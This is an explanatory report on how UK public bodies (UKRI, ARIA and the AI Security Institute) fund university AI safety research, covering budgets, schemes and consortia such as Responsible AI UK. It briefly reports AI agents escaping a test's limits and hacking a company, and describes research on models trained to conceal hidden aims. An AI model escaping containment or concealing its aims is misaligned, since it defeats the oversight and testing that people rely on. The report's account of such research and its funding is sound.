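# UK public funding for university AI safety research: UKRI, ARIA and the AI Security Institute

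## How public research money reaches a British university

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether the harm comes from a system that pursues the wrong aim, a person who misuses it, or an institution that relies on it too heavily. British university researchers in this field can apply to three public funders. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) contains the national research councils. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research that its programme directors steer closely. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside government, tests advanced AI models and also makes grants. Most of these funders' AI safety schemes date from 2023 or later, and they add to a much older and larger system that funds university research in general.

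### Block grants and project grants

That older system is called dual support because the money travels by two routes. According to the British Academy's *Recurrent Research Funding Across United Kingdom*, research councils award grants for specific projects after competitive peer review, while separate funding bodies pay each institution a recurrent block grant calculated by formula. A researcher who wants a project grant proposes a topic, a team and a budget. The university decides where to spend its block grant.

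Each UK nation has its own body for block grants. England's is Research England, part of UKRI. Its main payment for research is quality-related (QR) funding, worth about £2bn a year. According to UKRI's *QR funding and the REF*, roughly £1.3bn of that depends on the volume and quality of a university's research. The funding bodies measure both through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment held every three to seven years. Universities submit examples of their research, evidence of its effects outside academia and an account of their research environment. More than 1,000 assessors on 34 subject panels grade the submissions. The last REF was in 2021 and the next is due in 2029, so allocations change little from year to year. Research England allocates the rest of QR using other data, including doctoral supervision and research income from charities and businesses.

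QR money is not earmarked by subject once it reaches a university. A computer science department that did well in 2021 may now be using it to pay for a lecturer's time on AI safety, and that spending will not appear in any list of AI safety grants. Totals based on named schemes therefore leave out some public support, and it is hard to say how much.

Ministers decide the balance between the two routes. In early 2025 Research England modelled QR cuts of up to £100m, and universities worried that ministers would shift money towards projects closer to the government's growth agenda. In April ministers said they would keep the balance unchanged, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI budget quells fears over dual support research system* (2025). Since then, project funding has been the less steady of the two. UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) shows that new awards fell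 to 3,567, from 5,733 the year before. UKRI attributes this partly to pauses in some funding calls and partly to a decision, late in the year, to commit less money upfront.

### The funders and the departments behind them

Parliament votes money to a government department, which passes some of it to the public bodies it sponsors. The department agrees each body's objectives and oversees it without running it day to day. From 2023 until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsored UKRI and ARIA, which have their own boards and publish their own accounts. AISI, by contrast, was part of DSIT.

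On 21 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy go to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation go to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026) confirms that BIST now sponsors UKRI. The government's fact sheet does not mention ARIA. DSIT was still ARIA's sponsor when ARIA's chief executive signed its latest accounts, two weeks before the break-up. BIST is the likely successor because it took over science and innovation.

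Heloise Dunlop criticises the change in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government. She argues that DSIT had only just got through the trouble of being set up, and that three departments with wider briefs will find it harder to coordinate. For AI safety research, the change means that AISI and UKRI, which used to share a department, now have different ones.

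**UKRI** brings together nine councils: seven research councils, Research England, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. It invests more than £9bn a year and accounted for 64% of DSIT's spending in 2025-26. The government fixes the total and the broad priorities. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets out a settlement of £38.6bn for the four years from April 2026, under three main headings: curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and innovative companies. Within those limits, UKRI's board and the councils' executive chairs plan the spending, and peer reviewers judge individual proposals. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds most computer science, so it is the research council that AI researchers deal with most. Its executive chair takes advice from a council of outside members from universities, business and the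 public sector.

**ARIA** is far smaller, with 86 staff in March 2026, and gives individuals much more say over what it funds. A programme director picks a neglected area of research, designs and runs a programme, and can stop projects and move the money elsewhere. ARIA's executives approve each programme, and its board oversees strategy and risk. The law that created the agency allows it to give particular weight to research with large potential benefits, even when the risk of failure is high. ARIA calls a person or team it funds a "Creator".

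**AISI**, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is mainly a laboratory. According to DSIT (2026), it has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced AI models. Grants are secondary to that work, though important for universities. Because AISI is part of a government department, its grants come from the department's money, and ministers answer for them directly. It is also close to the centre of government. In September 2026 its Vice-Chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI and ARIA signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025.

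### What counts as the cost of a project

Universities price a research project at its full economic cost (fEC), which includes a share of the institution's spending on buildings, administration and staff time. Many calculate it using the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), a common method. UKRI's *Full economic costing fund headings* defines directly incurred costs as those that arise plainly from the project, such as a research assistant's salary, and the university charges what it actually spent. Directly allocated costs cover resources that the project shares with other activities, and the university charges an estimate. Indirect costs, or overheads, are general expenses such as central administration, which the university spreads across all its projects. UKRI's guidance lists building costs under a separate heading, which covers maintenance, utilities, cleaning and security, and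 does not ask applicants to justify the amount. UKRI usually pays most of the full economic cost, and the university has to find the rest.

### Four kinds of research

"AI safety" covers several kinds of work, and the funders do not all want the same ones.

*Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In a typical project, researchers might train a model to have a hidden aim, then test whether a new training method removes the aim or only teaches the model to conceal it.

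*Assurance* produces evidence that a system meets stated requirements, such as test results, a mathematical proof, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Inspect, AISI's open-source platform for running tests on AI models, is an assurance project. Tests give people information about a model's behaviour but do not improve it.

*AI security* is work to prevent the misuse of AI, attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with them. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is mostly AI security work. Its goal is to let AI agents (systems that act on a person's behalf) negotiate with one another securely and check one another's claims.

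*Systemic safety* means protecting institutions and infrastructure from the effects of AI in use, without changing the models themselves. For example, a project could study what happens to a payments network when many banks use the same model to check for fraud and that model fails.

These categories overlap. A proof that a power grid controller will never exceed its limits is assurance by method, but an applicant could reasonably present it as systemic safety too. Estimates of the funding for each category therefore depend a good deal on who classifies the projects.

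### Announced, awarded, committed and spent

Funders and ministers use several terms for research money, and the sums these terms refer to can differ greatly. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which covers the year to 31 March 2026, has an example of each term.

*Announced* money is a sum that a funder has made public, often before anyone has applied for it. In February 2026 ARIA announced £50m for a Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups will be able to try out new AI hardware. An announced sum may cover several years of spending and may include money from partners. The announcement alone does not entitle any university to funding.

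Money is *awarded* when the funder has promised it to named recipients. ARIA awarded and contracted new agreements worth £221m in 2025-26, down from £295m the year before. That total would include an agreement signed in the last week of March, even if the team had not yet received any money.

*Committed* is the most ambiguous of these terms. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, writes that more than £500m has been committed across its programmes, which is consistent with the £514.1m total value of the agreements active at the end of the year. But that total includes work already done and charged for. The formal note on commitments excludes that work and puts the figure at £370.4m, with £202.9m to come within a year and £167.5m after that. Even this money is not guaranteed, because a 60-day break clause lets ARIA end future payments.

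Actual spending is lower still. ARIA recorded £128.5m of research and development spending in 2025-26, up from £16.5m in 2024-25 as its first programmes got going. Not all of this had reached laboratories by the end of March. ARIA records spending when a recipient's work creates a right to payment but pays only after verifying the claim, so it still owed an estimated £28.7m for research already in the accounts. The £128.5m also includes some of ARIA's own costs, such as programme workshops.

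ARIA's funding for 2025-26 can therefore be correctly given as £514m, £370m, £221m or £128m, depending on what is counted. None of these figures is specific to universities or AI safety. Universities received 38.3% of the funding that ARIA awarded that year by value, which would be about £85m of the £221m, but ARIA does not separate British universities from foreign ones in that share. It spent £14.6m, or 11% of the research total, on Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that contains its Safeguarded AI programme, up from £2.3m the year before. Adding different funders' totals together can count the same money twice, because public bodies also fund each other. For example, ARIA has made grants to the Natural Environment Research Council, which is part of UKRI.

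### The main schemes

The sums below are those announced when each scheme launched. Some schemes are much broader than AI safety. For instance, the 20 Turing AI Fellows named by UKRI (2026) work on subjects ranging from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety.

| Scheme | Funder | Launch | Announced at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UKRI | 2020 | £33m |
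| Responsible AI UK | UKRI | 2023 | £31m |
| AI doctoral training centres (12 centres) | UKRI | 2023 | £117m |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | 2024 | £59m |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | 2024 | £8.5m |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | 2025 | £5m |
| The Alignment Project | AISI and partners | 2025 | £15m, including partners' money |
| Turing AI Fellowships, latest round | UKRI | 2026 | 20 fellowships |

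## UK policy from the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

UKRI was funding research on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020, but public money aimed at the risks of the most capable AI models came later. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised an initial £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team inside DSIT. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

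### A taskforce becomes an institute

The taskforce's first brief covered British capability in foundation models as well as their safety. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, concentrated on safety, and in September 2023 the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced of their day.)

The taskforce hired university researchers more than it funded their research. Hogarth brought in Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge, and the team worked with specialist companies and non-profits on testing models. The taskforce ran no open grant competition, so academics could not apply for any of the £100m to fund projects in their own departments.

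In November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers said they would maintain the taskforce's 2024-25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. They also gave its researchers priority access to new public supercomputers.

In May 2024 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5m in grants for research on systemic safety, which AISI would award in partnership with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, Donelan called the programme the second phase of her plan, now that AISI had systems for evaluating models. The grants allowed UK-based academics to seek project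 money from AISI while keeping their university posts.

### The computing cuts of 2024

Research on large models needs computing power as well as salaries. To test whether a training method removes a hidden aim from a model, researchers have to train that model, often many times, on chips that few departments can afford. The Conservative government responded by setting up the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a network of public supercomputers for AI research, and by November 2023 had promised it £300m. The network's first two machines were Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge.

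Labour won the July 2024 general election, and a month later DSIT shelved £1.3bn of computing projects. About £800m was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500m would have expanded the AIRR. Ministers said their predecessors had announced both projects without setting aside the money.

Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead, and the decision did not affect existing safety grants. But researchers lost the prospect of more computing capacity later in the decade. The University of Edinburgh was worse off because it had already constructed a building for its machine.

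### What the Action Plan asked for

Peter Kyle, Labour's first science secretary, commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who also chairs ARIA, to write a national plan for AI. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, contains 50 recommendations. Most concern data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services, but three relate directly to safety research in universities.

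Recommendation 23 was to "continue to support and grow" AISI, so that it could "maintain and expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience research". Clifford argued that AISI had been the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release, and that its success was giving Britain international influence. He also wanted any new regulation of frontier models to preserve the trust AISI had built.

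Recommendation 29, on assurance, was the one that offered academics new grants. Clifford asked the government to spend heavily on new assurance tools, partly by enlarging AISI's "systemic AI safety fast grants programme", and to back tools that check whether AI systems perform as claimed.

Recommendation 30 was vaguer. It asked ministers to consider "the full potential of the Alan Turing Institute" as part of the wider institutional landscape.

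DSIT published the government's response on the same day and agreed to all three, but its promises varied in strength. It said it would confirm AISI's budget at the coming Spending Review and intended to make the institute a statutory body. A statutory body has its own legal basis, so ministers usually can't abolish it without Parliament. DSIT said only that it would "seek to prioritise additional funding" for the systemic safety grants.

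A year later, DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. On assurance, DSIT listed a roadmap for third-party assurance, a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and an £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund, due to open for applications in spring 2026. DSIT says these measures are intended to build a domestic market for assurance services and global standards for testing. That is quite different from a grants programme for academic research, and the update does not report any expansion of the systemic safety grants. It does mention the Alignment Project, a separate AISI-led consortium that the AI minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, valued at up to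 £27m.

Clifford's recommendation on the Turing Institute led Kyle to propose a change that Clifford had not spelled out. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair of the institute's trustees, proposing that it shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability. When a peer later asked what this would mean for the institute's other AI research, Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, replied for the government that the reforms would build on existing strengths. University researchers whose work was unrelated to defence still had reason to worry, since the Turing had been a partner in AISI's first grants.

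### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, a month after the Action Plan, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

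Kyle presented the new name as a clearer label for existing work, saying in a written statement to the Commons that it better reflected the priorities the team "have always focused on". He did not announce a new budget with it. For applicants, the first visible sign of the change was the £5m Challenge Fund, which AISI launched soon afterwards for research on AI security. It offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. However, the name of a funding call is weak evidence of what the funder will support, and only the projects AISI went on to choose can show whether its priorities changed.

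### The 2025 Spending Review

A Spending Review sets departments' budgets for several years. The review that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, published on 11 June 2025 gave DSIT £2bn to carry out the Action Plan, including £240m for AISI, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. ARIA was to get at least £1bn over the four years to 2030. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) compared this with the £800m ARIA had received for its first five years.

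In October DSIT (2025) broke the settlement down by year and raised ARIA's total to £1.22bn. The amounts below are in millions of pounds.

| | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Four years from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,220 |
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 | 38,586 |

AISI's £240m settlement would at best have kept the institute the same size, although Clifford had asked the government to grow it. Its budget was due to fall by 9% in 2026-27 and then stay at £60m while prices rose. DSIT's progress update of January 2026 described the £240m as money to expand the institute's work, but according to a footnote to the October plans, the funding is for "planned activity to maintain current operations".

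A flat budget matters to universities because AISI funds outside grants and its own laboratory from the same money. Unless a partner pays, AISI must spend less on something else to fund a new round of grants. The settlement also included no separate commitment to outside researchers, so AISI could shift money between them and its laboratory without breaking any public commitment.

ARIA's planned budget, by contrast, more than doubles between 2025-26 and 2029-30, and DSIT says it will look for chances to add more. None of the money is earmarked for AI safety, so AI safety researchers benefit only if a programme director picks their subject or an existing programme expands. ARIA has also been slower to spend than DSIT expected. DSIT recorded £152m of spending by ARIA in 2025-26, against £184m in the October plans.

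UKRI's budget is about 160 times AISI's and rises by 13% over the period. Even a small change in UKRI's priorities could therefore redirect more money than AISI has to give. All these figures are plans, which DSIT warns are only a guide. DSIT reserves the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and drop investments that perform poorly. One of its examples of an underspend is a funding call that attracts too few applicants.

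### How much AISI passes on

Most of AISI's budget pays for its own staff and computing. Its technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it needs a lot of computing power to test those companies' models. Civil Service World described it as a DSIT directorate that conducts research and builds infrastructure.

The exact share that AISI spends on outside grants is harder to establish, because DSIT's 2025-26 accounts do not list AISI separately in their table of spending by main area. The sums announced for its grant schemes allow a rough upper estimate. The Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund had £13.5m between them at launch, and the Alignment Project adds as much as £27m. If AISI had paid the whole £40.5m itself in just two years, 2025-26 and 2026-27, grants would have taken about 32% of its planned budget of £126m.

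The true proportion is probably much lower, because partners supply part of the Alignment Project's money, the three schemes did not all fall within those two years, and not all the grants go to British universities. An academic who reads that the government has "backed AISI with £240m" can therefore expect only a small part of it to be open to applications.

AISI also competes with universities for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI pays less than the private sector, yet it has drawn top technical people into government. A department that wins an AISI grant may have to compete with AISI for the person it hoped to hire.

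### Free computing as support in kind

The government reversed most of the 2024 computing cuts within a year. In the Action Plan, Clifford recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. He had not studied the case for an exascale machine but urged ministers to settle the question as soon as possible. The 2025 Spending Review funded the AIRR expansion and provided up to £750m for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025*.

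Isambard-AI opened in July 2025. DSIT then earmarked up to £250m for extra cloud capacity, and in January 2026 it said it would expand Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by that spring. DSIT's accounts put the total cost of the twentyfold expansion of the AIRR at £1bn, while the prime minister's foreword to the progress update gives £2bn for expanding UK computing capacity by the same factor. The larger sum probably includes the Edinburgh machine. Spending has lagged here too, with DSIT's AI group underspending by £21.3m in 2025-26 because of what the accounts call "the supercomputer project".

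The AIRR gives successful academic applicants free computing time rather than money. This can make projects possible that no ordinary grant would cover, such as training a mid-sized model dozens of times with small variations. But computing time does not pay research assistants' salaries or contribute to a department's overheads. Comparisons between funders also tend to omit it, because they usually count only cash.

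Safety researchers share the AIRR with everyone else who works on AI, including businesses and start-ups. Clifford argued that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact", and recommended letting programme directors assign large blocks of time to projects of national importance, much as ARIA's directors do with money. DSIT agreed. The Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT created to support British AI companies, made an early allocation under this approach to a Cambridge team building MACE, a model that simulates materials at the level of atoms. How much computing time alignment research receives under this system could depend heavily on whether a director cares about it.

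### New money and unfinished business in 2026

The promise to make AISI a statutory body has not led to new powers. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still could not compel companies to share their models and relied on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. Ministers have been free to reshape the institute, renaming it in February 2025 and taking it out of DSIT in July 2026. Academics planning a five-year research programme around AISI's grants have to allow for more such changes.

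Pressure for firmer rules grew over the summer, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The letter also addressed Matt Clifford's intention to remain ARIA's chair after accepting a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. This matters to universities because an ARIA award can give the agency a close view of unpublished work that an AI company might want to see.

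In October, ahead of the Budget on the 28th, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for AISI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the wider package to growing concern about security incidents during testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The increase is large compared with the 2025 settlement. If it were spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI's annual budget would rise from £60m to £100m. But the Treasury did not give a timetable. It described the money as support for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants. The same package included £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab and a £25m challenge fund for companies and researchers working on AI and cyber security. University groups in those two fields may see new opportunities sooner than groups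 working on alignment.

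## Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Responsible AI UK

Several years before AISI made its first grants, UKRI was paying universities to study whether people could rely on AI systems. It funded this research through two large consortia. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme began in 2020 with £33m, and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) followed in May 2023 with funding until March 2028. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, directed the central TAS hub and runs RAi UK. UKRI funded the TAS hub and the programme's main research projects separately, but it gave RAi UK's central team one large grant, and that team chose and funded smaller projects.

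### A hub and six nodes

EPSRC ran TAS with money from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines autonomous systems as technologies that gather information, learn and make decisions with little or no human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones and some ordinary software.

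The hub was a partnership between Southampton, King's College London and the University of Nottingham. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from Nottingham's Horizon digital economy institute, said the hub would start in September 2020, coordinate the rest of the programme and act as its "shop window". Most of the research took place in separate projects called "nodes", which each studied one aspect of trust. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six nodes.

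| Node | Leader | Lead university at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |

Southampton said the hub received £12m of the £33m. The resilience and verifiability nodes received £3m each, according to RoboStar (2020), a York research group that worked on both. National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* gives the same figure for the trust node. If the other three nodes also received £3m each, the six nodes received £18m in total, leaving £3m of the £33m. That matches the £3m UKRI (2021) offered in February 2021 for projects on responsibility, worth £400,000 to £700,000 each. Horizon had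 expected seven nodes, so UKRI probably divided the seventh node's money among these smaller projects.

*Selected projects*, a list kept by Schneiders, a researcher who worked on both programmes, gives a different figure for the hub, £14,069,722. The difference may be money that UKRI added after the launch.

Each node was a consortium. The resilience node drew on five universities and included lawyers, philosophers and psychologists as well as engineers. Mousavi moved from Leicester to King's. The verifiability node's paper, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (2022) by Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, also has authors from York, Manchester, Sheffield, Leeds and Durham. The verifiability node had 42 months of funding, according to Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability*.

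Verification means checking that a system has a stated property. Engineers may use a mathematical proof to check that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed, but rely on simulations to check how it behaves around people. If they describe the robot differently for each check, they may not be able to combine the results. According to the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System*, York's part of the node was to develop formal notations that support several verification techniques and many kinds of property at once.

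### Trustworthy and trusted

UKRI wanted autonomous systems to work as expected for their purpose, and wanted developers to design and test them to be reliable and appropriate in their legal, ethical and social setting. Horizon adds that people should judge trustworthiness both through objective assurance and certification and through the views of users, industry and the public.

These two standards can conflict, because people may trust a machine that is not trustworthy. In a TAS project called Go Ahead I'm Listening, researchers built a robot that nodded and blinked as a person spoke to it, then tested whether this behaviour made people trust it too much or tell it more than they should. RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024), the consortium's first annual report, lists open-source software and design guidelines among the project's results but does not give the outcome of the test.

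*Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, UKRI's call for applications for the second consortium, listed qualities such as fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and security, and made defining "responsible and trustworthy" one of the winner's early tasks. RAi UK's definition is that AI should benefit everyone and should not cause harm or put people at an unfair disadvantage, which is broad enough to address both biased hiring tools and dangerous robots.

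The call also had an economic purpose. UKRI wanted businesses and the public to accept and adopt more AI, and saw responsible design as a way to achieve this. A project that showed people why they should not use a particular system would fit the definition of responsibility but would do little to increase adoption.

### A grant that makes grants

UKRI offered a single award of up to £25m, and possibly £5m more. It would pay 80% of full economic cost, so £30m would support work costing £37.5m. An expert panel assessed the applications and interviewed the leading teams, without the usual postal peer review.

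UKRI suggested splitting the initial money roughly equally between the leadership team and its research, a flexible fund for further projects by the consortium, and a fund for "mini competitions" and other work with outside researchers. It warned that applicants without links to a large part of its existing AI portfolio would not be competitive, which gave the TAS team an advantage. Southampton, King's and Nottingham formed the core of the winning bid, joined by researchers from universities including Cambridge, Glasgow, Swansea, Queen's Belfast and UCL.

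Published figures for the award vary with the date and what they include. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* announced £31m in 2023, of which King's College London received £5m. UKRI later committed another £4m, bringing the total to the £35m that RAi UK now quotes. Schneiders lists £26,768,601, which is probably the core grant alone.

UKRI kept considerable control over the money. It appointed a representative to the advisory board, fixed the spending profile for the first two years and required the consortium to report any variation of more than 5% from the annual plan. It also scheduled a second-year review to settle plans for the remaining three years.

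RAi UK opened its first competition two months after it started. In its first year it built a portfolio of 23 projects involving 28 UK universities, from more than 370 applications. Seven projects helped existing research reach users, and 11 set up partnerships with institutions abroad. Two "satellite" projects, which UKRI paid for separately, studied public attitudes and productivity. The other three were the much larger "keystone" projects.

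Even the small grants were competitive, with 78 proposals for the international scheme's 11 places. According to RAI UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023), the full call for the keystone scheme came out on 30 November 2023, expressions of interest were due on 15 December, and projects were to start on 1 May. Researchers without partners at other universities had little time to find them.

UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* reports that the keystone projects were awarded about £3.5m each, or £10.5m in total. That is 72% of the £14.6m that RAi UK says it distributed in its first year. "Distributed" must mean awarded rather than spent, because the keystone projects had only just begun and UKRI's original plan allowed for £4m of spending in 2023-24.

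Some of the money was distributed through a further competition. UKRI gave £750,000 to Public Voices in AI, the satellite project on public attitudes, which set aside up to £195,000 for four smaller projects with groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers. This can bring in people who would not apply to a research council. But each extra competition needs staff and reviewers, and RAi UK's central operations team alone had ten people in 2024.

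### What the projects did

**DOMINOS**, led by Calinescu at York, is the clearest example of verification work in the RAi UK portfolio. The project studied how engineers can check that an autonomous system will follow legal, ethical and social rules, even when something unexpected happens. For example, a hospital robot might be required to record every patient's symptoms but also to stop recording when a patient objects. If a patient does object, the robot cannot obey both rules, so one needs to take priority.

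The team built software that lets people write such rules in a precise form, then checks them for faults before the system goes into use. The team also built tools for identifying disruptions, such as human error or a deliberate attack, and planning a response. The researchers collected real cases to work on, including DAISY, a robot that helps assess patients in emergency departments, and a forest-monitoring system.

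RAi UK (2025) reports that the project won a distinguished paper award at a leading software engineering conference and informed an international guide to verifying autonomous systems. The team is now applying the methods to a robot for breast screening. This suggests that other engineers find the work useful, but the software can only check the rules that people give it, and RAi UK does not report a trial showing that it prevents failures in practice.

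**PROBabLE Futures** is a four-year keystone project on law and policing, led by Marion Oswald at Northumbria University. Many police AI tools produce probabilities. A face recognition system, for instance, may report that two images are probably of the same person. Oswald's team is studying what happens to that uncertainty as the result passes from the police to prosecutors, judges and probation officers. One danger is that a tentative match will be presented in court as a firm identification.

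The researchers examine AI tools that police forces and courts already use, and assess safeguards such as independent scrutiny panels. They have brought together mock trial studies from several countries to see how uncertain AI evidence affects legal proceedings. They have produced a checklist for police forces and given evidence to government bodies and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. RAi UK credits the project with "exceptional policy influence", but its examples are mostly of officials receiving advice rather than changing rules because of it.

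**AdSoLve**, led by Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London, is the keystone project that deals most directly with current AI models. It develops tests for large language models in medicine and law, where a fluent but wrong answer can do serious harm. RAi UK says three NHS trusts piloted the project's toolkit, with a 15% reduction in identified demographic bias and a 20% increase in clinicians' confidence in the AI's output.

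Those numbers are hard to interpret because RAi UK does not explain how the team measured bias or how many clinicians took part. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the AI's answers are reliable enough to justify it. The TAS researchers had the same problem with their nodding robot.

The third keystone project, **PHAWM** at the University of Glasgow, is developing ways for people without technical training to audit AI systems. Its researchers held workshops with 17 patients, teachers and parents, and worked with 96 people from museums and other cultural heritage organisations. Both groups preferred to record "events" rather than "harms", so that an audit could cover good outcomes too. The team had released the first version of its software by October 2025.

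### Little work on frontier models

TAS began two years before ChatGPT was released, and it continued to focus mainly on robots and vehicles. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists 26 exhibition stands, none of which presents research on the safety of a frontier model. Their subjects include smart wheelchairs, an AI jazz quartet, drone swarms and forest pests.

RAi UK focuses much more on generative AI. AdSoLve is about language models, half of PHAWM's case studies involve generative systems, and several smaller projects study chatbots in schools or small businesses. But most of this research concerns what happens when an organisation uses a model built by someone else. None of the case studies in RAi UK's 2025 report involves looking for hidden aims in a model or training one to follow its developers' intentions more closely.

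AdSoLve, the only keystone project devoted entirely to language models, accounts for about 10% of the £35m. Counting the smaller projects would raise the share for generative AI, but the share for alignment research would still be close to zero. This is partly because applications for the RAi UK award closed in February 2023, before the government had set up the Foundation Model Taskforce.

The consortium has some links to work on frontier AI. Ramchurn was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, focusing on sustainability. Another RAi UK researcher, Shuang Ao, won 50,000 hours of processor time on Isambard-AI for experiments that combine AI, climate policy and finance.

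### Results and what comes next

Most of the published evidence about results comes from the consortia themselves. By August 2025, RAi UK's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 public and professional engagement activities and 36 influences on policy in Researchfish, a system for reporting outcomes to funders. They also recorded £1.9m of further funding, although Ramchurn estimates the total at £3m or more. These figures show that the consortium has been active, but the publication count gives every paper equal weight, regardless of its influence.

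It is even harder to say what the £33m for TAS achieved. King's describes recommendations on safety and trust in *Trustworthiness by design*, and the 2024 showcase displayed many prototypes, but neither compares the programme's results with what the same researchers might have done with ordinary project grants.

The clearest legacy of TAS is RAi UK. In April 2023, a month before the new award began, the TAS hub commissioned a set of projects designed to carry over into it. One examined whether people would act on legal advice from a language model. Staff, including the head of operations, also moved to RAi UK, and Calinescu's team continued to work on DAISY. RAi UK therefore did not have to build a research community from nothing, but many of the same people set the direction of UKRI's work in this area for most of a decade.

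RAi UK's plans for 2026 include a pilot in one NHS integrated care system, support for start-ups, closer work with the police and defence sector, and better ways of measuring AI performance. Its grant ends on 31 March 2028. UKRI's conditions allow an extension only in exceptional circumstances and make the universities responsible for any overspend. Some of the consortium's early-career researchers have already found permanent posts, including lectureships at Southampton and Liverpool. Those still on fixed-term contracts will need other funding after the grant ends.

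## UKRI doctoral centres, fellowships and research labs in AI

RAi UK's £35m is a small part of what UKRI has promised to university AI research since 2023. UKRI has also announced £117m for doctoral training centres, a £100m package that included nine research hubs, up to £60m for two laboratories and £39m for fellowships, for a total of up to £316m. The clearest safety programme among these is a doctoral centre at York, which describes itself as devoted solely to the safety of AI. If York received an average share of the doctoral money, it accounts for nearly £10m, or 3% of the total. Two other doctoral centres work partly on safety, and counting both in full would raise the share to about 9%. These percentages are rough, since some researchers in the hubs and laboratories may also work on safety.

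### Doctoral centres

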